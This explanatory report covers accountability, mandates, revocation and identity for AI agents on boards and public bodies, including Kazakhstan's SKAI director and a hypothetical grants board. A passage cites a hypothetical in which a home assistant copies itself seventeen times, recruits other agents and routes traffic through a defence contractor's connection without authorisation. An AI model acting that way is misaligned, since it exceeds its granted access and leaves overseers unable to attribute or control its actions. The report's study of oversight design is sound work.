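# Accountability, audit trails and revocation for AI agents in institutional decisions

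## What AI agents do in institutional decisions, and what accountability means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools, messages or votes. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. For example, an agent might open a folder of grant applications, check each one against the rules, look up the applicant's earlier awards and send a recommendation to an officer. The definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

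Company boards, public bodies and tribunals have begun to use AI agents in their decisions. People bound by these decisions may want to know who made them, on what grounds, and how to get a wrong one changed. Institutions designed their usual answers (minutes, signatures, appeals and dismissals) for human decision-makers. An agent can do much of the work of making a decision, but nobody can cross-examine it under oath or sue it. An institution that uses an agent therefore needs a human who is accountable for it, an audit trail (the time-ordered record of what the agent and the humans around it received, did and approved) and a way to revoke the agent's authority.

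### Four roles

An agent's role is what the institution admits it to do: prepare material, advise, vote, or decide alone.

Preparing material means gathering, summarising and analysing what the human decision-makers will read. Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, is a well-documented example. *The Times* reported in April 2026 that Lloyds had brought an AI agent into its boardroom. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that it was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge doing so. Directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse papers before high-level meetings, and Quinn, in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, adds that it has access to confidential board material. The bank's corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, described its use more modestly,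 telling Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to help people prepare, through faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives. Offering a broader range of perspectives is close to giving advice, and so is checking decisions for bias, which the agent reportedly also does. Pippa Begg, who runs the agent's supplier, Board Intelligence, imagines that the agent could later almost interrupt a meeting to disagree, but she calls giving an AI a formal legal vote a "dangerous leap".

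An adviser goes further and recommends a course of action to the decision-makers. International Holding Company (IHC), a listed investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave an agent this role in its boardroom. IHC (2024) announced that an agent named Aiden Insight would attend board meetings as a non-voting observer, with tasks including data analysis, risk assessment and compliance monitoring. Its first meeting was on 6 May 2024, according to a company statement carried by Zawya. A second version, which runs without outside cloud services, followed in 2025. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* lists some of the agent's recommendations after that year's first-quarter results: better tax planning, a stronger focus on information technology and AI, continued discipline in allocating capital, and vigilance about exposure to technology and energy markets. A human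 consultant might have given a large holding company much the same advice. These accounts rest on IHC's own statements, which do not show whether the board did anything differently as a result.

*The rise of AI board members*, a review from the International Bar Association (Bana and Julka, 2026), records another case besides IHC's. In 2024, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, an Australian property body, gave its board a virtual adviser called Alice Ing.

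When an agent votes, its output counts directly towards the result. An early case is Vital, a system that the Hong Kong venture capital fund Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed in 2014 to analyse biotechnology investments. Bana and Julka write that Vital earned voting rights on investment decisions, but they rely on a single press article from 2017, so the claim deserves some caution. The evidence is firmer for SKAI, an AI director that received a vote from Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. An advisory agent with no vote can also have more influence over an item than most of the people with votes, if it settles a tie. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job.

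An agent decides alone when its output takes effect without any further human act. None of the boardroom cases that Bana and Julka collect involves such an agent, and they say that most legal frameworks do not let a board transfer its core management authority to an AI system. Agents that decide alone are probably more common in offices that handle thousands of similar cases, because these offices have much more to gain from removing the human step than boards, which make few decisions and make them slowly. If an officer there confirms every recommendation without reading it, the agent is in effect deciding alone, even if nobody gave it that role and the rules describe it as an adviser.

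### How common each role is

Surveys of boards cover the preparing role fairly well but barely touch the other roles. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports that 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise board papers or meeting materials. OnBoard (2026), a supplier of board software, puts use among directors at 92%.

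A survey that Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance ran in March and April 2026 seems at first to contradict this. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), which covers 92 public companies, 47% of those who answered said their company did not expressly support AI in board and committee work, and 71% were unsure whether their board had used it in meeting-related activities. MFDF's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards’ Use of AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that 25% of public companies permitted AI without providing a standard tool and 8% offered a company-approved tool.

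Much of the gap probably reflects who answered. Nolen's respondents were directors describing their own habits, while Deloitte's were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers describing what they knew of their directors' habits. Both sets of figures can be right if directors are using tools that the company's secretary has not heard about, and 49% of Nolen's directors had heard of board members using consumer products for board work. This makes accountability harder, because an institution can hardly explain a tool's part in a decision if it does not know that anyone used the tool. Few boards have rules that would reveal such use. Deloitte found that 51% of public companies had no board-specific policy on AI, and that only 8% set any expectation of human review, source validation or accuracy checks.

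The high figures need discounting in any case. "Used in the past six months" is a loose test because it counts occasional use. *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (Ciccarelli, 2026) describes an August 2025 poll in which 10% of directors used generative AI regularly and 31% were only dabbling. Diligent, which co-ran that poll and Nolen's, sells board software, as does OnBoard. A director who pastes a report into a chatbot is also not using an agent as defined above. For agents that prepare board material, 82% is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

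The evidence for AI advisers with a seat at the table is a few named cases rather than counts. Voting is rarer still. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this remains "very uncommon". The surveys include no figure for agents that decide alone. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, reports that 84% of directors in a survey of 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs said their boards had discussed which decisions should stay human-led. Board Intelligence, which supplies the Lloyds agent, published this work. Birchall, citing the same survey, reports that 49% of boards are actively reviewing the question, a stricter test than having discussed it.

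### A grants board with one artificial member

Suppose that a public grants board has six human members and one AI agent, and that the board's rules give the agent a vote. A motion needs four of the seven votes to pass. The board is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agent acts for.

Each funding round brings in 1,200 applications. The agent screens all of them, at 24 a working day, and recommends rejecting 900. One programme officer confirms those rejections, and the applications never reach the board. The board, where the agent also has a vote, decides on the other 300. For three-quarters of applicants, the agent's only role is to advise the officer.

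During one round a faulty update to the agent runs for ten working days before anyone notices.

| | Whole round | Ten days of the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Working days of screening | 50 | 10 |
| Applications screened | 1,200 | 240 |
| Rejected after screening | 900 | 180 |
| Sent on to the board | 300 | 60 |

The agent rejects 75% of applications in both columns, an average of 18 a day. A manager who watched only the daily number of rejections would have seen nothing unusual, because the fault changes which applications fail but not how many. Many of the 180 rejected applications might have failed under the sound version too, but some of the 60 that went through may have taken places that should have gone to other applicants.

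### Accountability as a relation

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a word of praise, close to "responsible" or "open". Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, uses a narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Critics were accusing the European Union of accountability deficits, but it was unclear how anyone could establish that one existed, so he wanted a definition that researchers could use to check whether accountability was missing. Under his definition, one party (the actor) must explain what it did, and why that was justified, to another (the forum). The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result.

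For the grants board, the forum might be a court, an auditor or the ministry that supplies the money. The actor might be the programme officer, the chair or the board as a body, since Bovens allows the actor to be an individual or an organisation. The AI agent might also seem to be an actor, because it screened the application. Whether it is one can be tested against each part of the definition.

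Explanation looks the easiest, because the agent will return fluent reasons if the ministry asks why it recommended rejection. The ministry has to check by other means whether those reasons describe what actually produced the recommendation. Bovens also requires that the actor be obliged to explain. A programme officer who refuses to answer breaches that duty and can face consequences, whereas an agent that returns no answer has malfunctioned, and the duty to get an answer falls on whoever runs it.

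The forum can judge the agent's decisions with little trouble. An auditor can examine the agent's 180 rejections and find them unsound, just as an engineer can find a bridge unsound, but this is an assessment of a product. Fault in the sense that matters to a complainant still has to lie with a person or body that should have acted differently, for instance by testing the update before it went live.

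An AI agent cannot itself face consequences for a decision. It has no money to pay a fine or damages, no salary to lose and no legal personality that would let anyone sue it. McEnteggart told Birchall, "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law".

The board could switch the agent off or have its supplier retrain it, and these measures partly resemble dismissal and discipline. Retraining changes later conduct, which is one purpose of punishing people. But the burden of switching the agent off falls on the board, which loses a screener, and on the staff who take over the work, while the rejected applicant gains nothing. The prospect of dismissal also gives a human officer a reason to take care beforehand, and a forum that wanted to rely on the same effect in an agent would first have to show that it exists.

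Courts can hold companies to account, even though companies aren't human, because the law treats a company as a person, and because a company has assets a court can seize and officers a court can summon. A future law might give agents something similar, such as a compulsory fund to pay for the harm they cause. An applicant could then recover money, but a human would still have to appear and explain the decision.

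Until that happens, people have to fill the actor's role. Bana and Julka conclude the same about company directors, who keep their duties of care and loyalty however much an AI system shapes the discussion. The board therefore needs an accountable person, a named human who answers for the agent's part in a class of decisions. That job may become harder as the tools improve. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026) suggests that courts, regulators and investors may come to judge directors partly on what they could have known with the analysis available to them. If they do, leaving the agent's warnings unread could count against a director as much as following its advice blindly.

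### Who answers, what caused it, what can be undone

Complaints about automated decisions tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a formula of Olsen's that already separates the first two. In it, accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as setting standards and being able to sanction.

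The board can appoint the person who will be accountable by recording a name before the round opens. That person answers for the 180 rejections even if she was on leave when the update was installed.

Attribution means establishing which human, agent or component caused an outcome, and how much each contributed. Here the possible causes include the update, whoever approved it, the agent's reading of the application, and the officer who confirmed the result. Nobody can settle this in advance, and the answer may differ between two applicants whom the agent rejected on the same afternoon. The agent can be a cause of the outcome without being answerable for it, and naming the accountable person does not show that she caused it.

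How much the board can undo depends on what has happened by the time someone finds the fault. If the board has not yet committed the round's money, it can reconsider an application from the ten days on equal terms. If the money has gone, the board may have to find more or take a grant back from someone who did nothing wrong. A new decision may come too late to help an applicant who dismissed her research team after the rejection. None of this depends on who was to blame, so the board can start repairing the damage before it agrees on the cause.

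Revocation and reversal are also separate remedies. Revocation withdraws an agent's authority to act from now on, while reversal undoes, annuls or retakes a decision already made. If the board revokes the agent's authority on the evening of the tenth day, the fault affects no more applications, but all 180 rejections still stand. If it reverses the rejections and leaves the faulty version running, it can expect about 18 more by the end of the following day. Revocation can take a single instruction, provided that someone has the power to give it and the agent has no other route to act. Reversal means finding 240 particular applications among the round's 1,200, including the 60 that went through to the board, and looking at each of them again.

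## Deciding whether the agent may advise, vote or decide

An institution has to choose an agent's role before appointing it, and the law limits that choice. The statute or charter that created the institution must give it the power to grant the role, and the resulting decisions must survive a challenge from someone who lost. An institution can meet one requirement without meeting the other. An arbitrator in Quebec was free to use AI for research, but a court annulled the award because AI had also drafted the reasons. Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers it unlawful for an AI agent to sit on the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund, but the board has kept the agent as a member and continued to meet.

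### What a decision-maker may hand over

Under an old maxim of administrative law, a delegate cannot delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). When a statute gives a power to a particular board or official, courts presume that the holder may not pass it on, or "sub-delegate" it. In Canada, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the presumption covers decisions that take real discretion or judgement, but not purely administrative work. A statute can displace the presumption, expressly or by implication, but a court can still ask whether the delegation was proper, and will look for standards and criteria that constrain whoever now decides.

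The Quebec Superior Court applied this maxim to AI in *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360). A claim for about $1.2 million over residential care placements had gone to arbitration, and the arbitrator dismissed it as out of time. When the claimants' lawyers read the reasons, they found citations to nonexistent articles and to four nonexistent decisions. The arbitrator had used AI to draft the reasons. The court set the award aside, although Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure makes arbitral awards difficult to overturn.

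The invented citations exposed the AI drafting, but the court's reasoning would probably apply to an award with perfect citations too, because none of it depends on the AI having made a mistake. In the paragraph Mondaq quotes, the court gave four grounds for requiring the arbitrator to write the decision personally: the parties had chosen this arbitrator, writing out the reasons helps to ensure an informed decision, the arbitrator must keep the deliberations secret, and the public has to be able to trust arbitration. The second ground matters most to an institution that wants an agent to draft, because it makes writing part of deciding. For example, someone who has to explain in writing why a claim fails may realize that it should succeed.

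The court had no objection to AI for research or administrative tasks. The commentary adds clerical work and, "arguably", citations to the permitted uses. Including citations is a little surprising, since they were what went wrong. Using AI for them is safe only if a human opens every authority the tool supplies.

The ruling concerns one private arbitration, and some of its grounds fit a public body poorly. For instance, applicants to a grants board do not choose its members. They still expect reasons, though, and public confidence matters at least as much when the money is public.

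On the grants board, the programme officer confirms the agent's 900 rejections. If the statute gives the power of refusal to the board, the board must first show that it could delegate that power to the officer. Even that would not establish that the officer may delegate it to the agent. Rejecting an application because it arrived after the deadline requires no judgement, so an agent could probably do it alone without violating the maxim. Rejecting a project as weak requires judgement, so the board would need both statutory authority and criteria tight enough to guide the agent before letting it do so alone. Separate legal limits on solely automated decisions might still apply.

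### Relying on the agent's advice

The human who takes an agent's advice bears the legal risk, even though advising looks like the safest role for an agent because a human still decides. One example is the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

Directors cannot personally recheck a company's accounts or redo its engineering studies, so Delaware's statute protects them when they rely on information, opinions and reports from officers, employees, board committees or outside experts, if they reasonably believe the source is reliable and competent. A July 2026 article for directors on Mondaq argues that AI does not fit neatly into this list, because the sources are meant to be people who can exercise professional judgement and take responsibility for it, and an AI system is not a person and can do neither. The article concludes that directors have to rely on the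 humans who use and validate the AI, rather than on its output.

This is one law firm's cautious reading and not a court's ruling, but it separates some common situations quite well. If a finance chief uses an agent to build a forecast, checks the assumptions and presents the result as her own, the directors are relying on an officer, which the statute plainly covers. If a director instead pastes the board papers into a chatbot the night before the meeting, there is no officer or expert between the output and the director's vote, and it is hard to see whom the director could claim to have relied on. The question is harder when an officer forwards the agent's analysis without reading it. The analysis is formally an officer's report, but directors who knew that nobody had checked it could hardly call their belief in it reasonable. Deloitte's survey found that few companies expect anyone to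 check AI output before a board uses it, so this last situation may be common.

AI advice can still help a director defend a decision. Under the business judgement rule, courts generally decline to second-guess directors who took reasonable care to inform themselves, and they have often held directors liable for uninformed decisions rather than for wrong ones. A director who used an agent to find the weak point in a proposal, and then questioned management about it, is better informed than one who didn't. Her defence would be stronger if she could show who validated the analysis and what limits and uncertainties that person reported.

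### SKAI, a director with a vote

Voting raises the question of power most sharply, because only members can vote and the law usually defines who can be a member. The best-documented case is SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). Samruk-Kazyna is the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil and gas, mining, railways and telecommunications. The Government is its only shareholder, and the Prime Minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs its board.

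SKAI joined Samruk-Kazyna's board on 26 September 2025, by decision of the Government as shareholder. According to the dates in the fund's *Board of Directors*, a human member had left the day before. The fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, and its *First in the Region* (2025) publicly described SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and draws on the fund's internal rules and its board decisions since 2008.

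Its first meeting, on 17 October 2025, covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to the official account, PrimeMinister.kz's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge, up 75% from 411 billion a year earlier, and forecast that the fund would significantly exceed its plan for the year. An analyst could have presented the same figures. The account also gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period, which looks like an error because there are fewer contracts than producers. A reader cannot tell whether it came from SKAI or from the press office.

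Birchall reports Zhakupov as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting, though the official account describes no votes. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) covers a government briefing in January 2026. By then SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, or 18 to 42 items in total. The fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI gave an opinion on each item and voted in favour of practically all of them, as the other members did. Human directors often vote together too, so this doesn't count against SKAI. But a vote that agrees with a near-unanimous board doesn't change the outcome, so these meetings offer no evidence of what happens when the agent's vote could change it.

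#### The natural-person rule

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings, not companies or other legal entities) to sit on a board of directors. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, challenged the fund on this point. The fund replied in writing, citing Article 8(1) of the special law on the fund, which says the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects.

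The reply relies on the principle that a special law can override a general one. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a lawyer's analysis of the appointment, finds no such override. The general law applies to the fund unless the special law provides otherwise, and Article 8(1) specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible. If Article 8(1) did remove the eligibility rule, the Government could also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's company law does not allow. Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 report also undercuts the fund's argument by stating that its criteria for selecting directors follow the law on joint-stock companies, which contains the natural-person rule.

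A defender of SKAI could instead argue from the rule's purpose. An older questionnaire on Kazakhstan's previous company law, published by the OECD, treats the rule as a way to keep legal entities off boards, and the rule's drafters were presumably not thinking about software. However, one good reason to exclude companies is that a director should be personally answerable, and this applies even more strongly to an agent, which doesn't have a company's assets or officers.

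*В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, a report by the Russian news agency TASS on 15 January 2026, quotes the financial regulator's letter to QAMS. The letter said that the natural-person rule is mandatory and applies uniformly to all joint-stock companies, whatever their ownership and whether or not the state takes part. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility, and that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI. QAMS also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment.

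#### From independent director to pilot

SKAI kept its seat after the letter, but the fund and its companies now describe the seat more modestly. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document that the fund's railway company filed in Hong Kong in 2026, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed by the sole shareholder. The fund's own 2025 report lists SKAI simply as a member and counts four independent directors, all human.

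bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* reported before the first meeting that SKAI would take part "under a testing regime", so this was not necessarily a retreat under pressure from the regulator. The new label also does not clearly solve the legal problem, since the regulator's letter, as TASS quotes it, makes no exception for pilots.

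Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained Zhakupov, the seat's most prominent supporter, in November 2026 on suspicion of corruption-related crimes, and the Government named his successor on 1 December, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The reports do not connect the case with SKAI. Bektenov promised stronger audit and risk committees and more personal responsibility for managers, according to Interfax's *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"*.

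#### Quorum, absentee ballots and challenges

Even someone who accepts an agent's appointment has to work out how it takes part. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, so the board needs to know whether SKAI counts. Public bodies have counted differently. After one human member left in the spring of 2026, KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, put the board at seven people. Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026), from the state news agency, reported the same change but put the board at six, leaving out SKAI, and named all six.

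Suppose the quorum is more than half of the members. Three humans and SKAI would meet it, with four of seven members, but if SKAI does not count, the same meeting has only three of six and cannot decide anything. Whether SKAI counts would matter most at poorly attended meetings, since the humans meet the quorum on their own when all of them are present.

Absentee voting raises a different problem, because SKAI may need people to act for it. When directors vote by ballot without meeting, the decision is valid only if the ballots that arrive in time form a quorum. Ospanov asks how SKAI would submit a ballot, and whether another person would sign it. A director may not delegate the job to anyone else, but staff have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and perhaps sign for it, and a court might treat some of this as delegation. The maxim applied to the Quebec arbitrator could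 therefore also apply to SKAI, although here a human would be acting for the machine.

A flawed decision stands unless someone entitled to challenge it does so. Under Article 58 of the company law, a director can challenge a board decision that breached the required procedure if the director was absent or voted against it. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harmed the shareholder's or the company's interests. The fund's only shareholder is the Government, which appointed SKAI, and the directors have so far mostly voted together. The board's decisions may well stand because nobody who could challenge them wants to.

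Outsiders who depend on the board's decisions still face some risk. The board sets the terms of large bond issues and approves major acquisitions and disposals, and Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund's group to consider seeking written assurances of compensation in case a decision is overturned on procedural grounds. An institution that gives an agent a vote of doubtful validity can therefore face harder negotiations even if it never loses a case.

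### The case for artificial directors

Kazakhstan's dispute is about what the law allows now, whereas Zhaoyi Li, a legal scholar, argues in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) that company law should change to admit AI agents as independent directors. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interests, as directors must for their company. *Bots as Corporate Directors* (Heminway, 2026) reviews Li's argument.

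Li starts from the weaknesses of human boards. Directors may serve their own interests at the company's expense, supposedly independent directors may owe their seats to the managers they oversee, and the quality of boards varies a good deal. An agent has no career to protect and no friends among the executives. Li would keep agents in the minority on boards and place them "between a human fiduciary and a tool". Legislatures would have to drop the rule that directors must be natural persons, require a certain number of human directors, and set term limits, renewal rules and voting rights for artificial directors. Shareholders would gain a right to sue an artificial director.

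Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that AI is free of emotion, stress and bias, and that it can point out when a director's position goes against the evidence. Mark Freebairn of Odgers doubts that AI is impartial and asks how anyone could test whether an algorithm's answer is right. He also fears groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand.

Li anticipates much of this. The objections she addresses include bias from training data, outputs that only appear objective, human directors who defer too much, and the loss of emotion, moral judgement and long-term vision. Courts might also extend the business judgement rule to an agent's output and so protect decisions that no human had thought through. Her answers rely on technical and procedural safeguards: varied data, impartial programmers, and rules for selecting and evaluating the agent.

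Judging by SKAI, independence will probably be harder to secure than this implies. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's own companies, the government's AI ministry owns the underlying model, and it draws partly on the board's own past decisions. An agent in this position has no personal ties to board members, but the people it is meant to oversee control its hardware and information. Impartial programmers would not fix that. An outside body would have to run the agent, or at least be able to inspect it.

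The right to sue also has a gap, because an agent has no money to pay damages. The law could make the supplier pay, but then the supplier would be accountable for the board seat, and it may be simpler to say so. Li in fact builds on an earlier proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson for firms that would provide board services.

Heminway is not persuaded that she should recommend an AI colleague to the boards she advises, and she thinks many questions remain open. But she also asks how much Li's artificial directors differ from the public, uncustomised tools that directors already rely on. Her question is fair because an unacknowledged adviser can influence a decision without any of the safeguards Li proposes. It may soon become a practical question in Delaware, which, according to Heminway, has announced plans to recognise an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that AI would direct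 in place of humans.

Much of what Li wants from an artificial director does not require a vote. Birchall reports that a director at one company that makes frequent acquisitions asks an AI tool to argue against every deal, so the board reliably hears the opposing case and no colleague has the awkward job of making it. The stronger argument for a vote is that human directors can ignore an adviser, but they can also outvote a minority member. Requiring them to respond to the AI's advice in writing might do more to make them listen.

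### A mandate for the grants board

The board should write down whichever role it chooses. A mandate is the written grant of authority to an agent. It states the agent's tasks and limits, how long the authority lasts and who granted it. The table sets out a mandate for the grants board's agent, first with a voting seat and then without one.

| Clause | Agent with a vote | Agent without a vote |
|---|---|---|
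| Source of authority | Board resolution, citing the statutory power to give a vote to a non-human member | Board resolution, citing the power to take advice |
| Accountable person | One named human | The same |
| Tasks | Screen 1,200 applications against the published criteria; make a recommendation on each; vote on the 300 that reach the board | Screen and recommend in the same way; give written advice on the 300 |
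| General limits | No final rejections; no contact with applicants; no drafting of the board's reasons; no new version without the accountable person's written approval | The same |
| Limits at meetings | No place in the quorum; no absentee ballot; no casting vote | No vote and no place in the quorum |
| Expiry | End of the round, or earlier if a court or regulator questions the vote | End of the round |
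| Escalation | Unclear criteria, missing documents and suspected fraud go to the programme officer; any motion with exactly three human votes in favour goes back for discussion | The same, without the rule on three votes |

The limit on new versions is a response to the faulty update that ran for ten working days. Under the limit, the update could not lawfully have gone live until a named person had approved it. That person would have had good reason to ask for a test first, though the fault might still have been missed. The ban on drafting reasons follows the Quebec ruling, and a board in a more permissive jurisdiction might relax the ban. The "no final rejections" rule leaves the 900 refusals with the programme officer, so the board still needs the power to delegate them to her.

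The agent's mandate should expire on a firm date because temporary arrangements tend to last. The Hong Kong filing calls SKAI's seat a pilot but gives no end date. The grants board's mandate covers the round's 50 working days of screening and the board meetings that follow, after which the agent has no authority until the board renews the mandate. Similarly, re-election of human directors at Samruk-Kazyna depends on a satisfactory performance review.

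Escalation rules should cover what happens when nobody answers, as well as who is asked. If the programme officer has not answered, the application should wait, because an agent that may treat silence as consent is deciding alone. The officer should be able to take a problem to the accountable person, who can suspend the agent without waiting for the next board meeting.

The agent's vote changes the outcome only when exactly three of the six human members support an award. A motion needs four votes, so an award with four or more human supporters passes whatever the agent does, and one with two or fewer fails. With exactly three, the award passes if the agent has a vote and supports it. If the agent has no vote and the board still requires four, the award fails.

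The awards that pass only because of the agent's vote are also the most open to legal challenge, because a court might strike out that vote. The escalation clause therefore sends them back for discussion. If the board then requires a fourth human vote, the agent's vote no longer decides anything, and the board carries the legal risk of a voting seat for no practical gain. A non-voting seat is better for this board unless its statute clearly permits the agent to vote and the board has a good reason to want awards with only three human votes to pass. However, the board's rules already give the agent a vote, so it needs the stricter version of the mandate until it amends them.

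## Identifying the agent, its version and its authority

The grants board's mandate forbids any new version of the agent without the accountable person's written approval. The board can enforce that clause only if it notices when the version changes. Suppose the supplier replaces the underlying model overnight but keeps the product's name. Records from before and after the change then carry the same name. When the fault comes to light ten working days later, nobody can identify the applications it affected, and the staff may not even know which night the model changed.

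To avoid this, the board needs canonical identifiers. A canonical identifier is the one authoritative name that all records use for an agent, model version, mandate or decision. Institutions already number their employees, invoices and case files this way. Agents are harder to number because "the agent" can refer to several things that change at different times.

### What needs a name of its own

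| Thing | On the grants board | What nobody can answer if it shares a name |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as office-holder | The seat that the board's rules created | Is this the same member that took part last year? |
| Running instance | One copy of the program, from start to stop | Which copy handled this application? |
| Model version | The supplier's model as it stood on a given day | Which applications did the faulty model screen? |
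| Configuration | Instructions, criteria, settings and tools | Did the results shift because of the model or because someone edited the instructions? |
| Principal | The board | For whom did the agent act? |
| Mandate | The board's resolution for this round | Did the agent have authority to do this on that day? |
| Decision | The refusal or award on one application | What exactly is the applicant appealing against? |

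It is easy to confuse an AI agent with the office it holds, though nobody confuses a human treasurer with the office of treasurer, which outlasts any one person. SKAI, the AI director at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is the name of both a board seat and a piece of software. If the fund replaced the underlying language model, the Government could not tell from the name whether it had appointed a new director, and would have to decide.

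The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls a related problem "identity drift". *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, explains that the term means an agent's capabilities change while its permissions stay the same. For example, an update might let the grants agent search the web, but it would still have the permissions the board granted when it could only read application forms.

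The most damaging login for an agent to share is probably a human's. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns in *Back to the Future* (2026) that people commonly give agents their personal passwords because this is the quickest way to get the agents working. If the programme officer did this, the database would record 900 rejections under her name. Nobody could distinguish the agent's recommendations from her confirmations, so the board could no longer show that a human had reviewed anything.

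Identifiers can also be too fine-grained. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) distinguishes the rule an institution declares for when two records concern the same thing from the rule its software applies. Suppose the board declares that correcting a spelling mistake leaves the funding criteria unchanged, but its software adds one to the version number at every edit. If a correction turns version 3 into version 4, a search for version 3 will miss everyone the agent screened afterwards, although each record is accurate. Case proposes an audit that looks for pairs of records that the declared rule treats as the same and the software treats as different. The supplier's silent update is the opposite error, because the software merges two versions the board would want to keep apart. Case's audit does not fail a system for merging versions, so the board needs a separate check.

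### The counting problem

Suppose the grants agent runs as three copies that start each morning, screen eight applications each and stop in the evening. Over 50 working days, that makes 150 instances, but only one seat and, after the update, two model versions. The right count depends on its purpose. The board counts one agent when it counts votes, a security officer tracing a leaked password must check 150 instances, and an applicant wants to know which of the two models read her form.

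*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how much worse this problem gets outside a single office. In its hypothetical, a householder in 2030 lets an assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the agent that authorised the routing. The number of AI actors involved might be one, 18 or many more.

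Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of AI identity in two. *Thin* identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must know whose money they are moving. *Thick* identity identifies the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. Proposals for thin identity are more developed. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed that instances of AI systems carry identifiers linking them to accountable parties. Arbel and colleagues accept that approaches like this could solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

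One proposal is a new kind of legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every act on its behalf would have to carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, and an act without one would not legally count as the A-corp's. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents. The law would then count A-corps rather than programs, just as it counts companies regardless of how many people work there.

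The certificate would establish thin identity, because the law would require each A-corp to have identifiable human owners. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives and competition. AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. If they choose badly, the A-corp will lose its resources and disappear.

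A legislature could adopt the certificate and the ownership rule without believing the rest, which is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. The prediction also fits a public body poorly. The grants agent's computing power doesn't depend on how well it chooses projects, so nothing would push it to screen them carefully. The board mainly needs thin identity and enough technical detail to find a fault.

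### How a signed credential ties an action to a mandate

The usual tool for thin identity is a signed delegation credential. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, the credential should let an outsider verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. South and colleagues compare this to the way a calendar app gets access to someone's calendar, but say agents require more care because they can do more.

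A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner signs a document with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the document afterwards, the check fails. On the grants board, the process could work like this:

1. The board enters the mandate in a register, with the accountable person, the permitted actions, the limits and the expiry date.
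2. In the morning an instance starts and generates its own pair of keys. The board's credential server checks that the instance has the approved configuration, then signs a credential that is valid for that day. The credential contains the identifiers of the board, agent, instance and mandate, the permitted actions, and the instance's public key.
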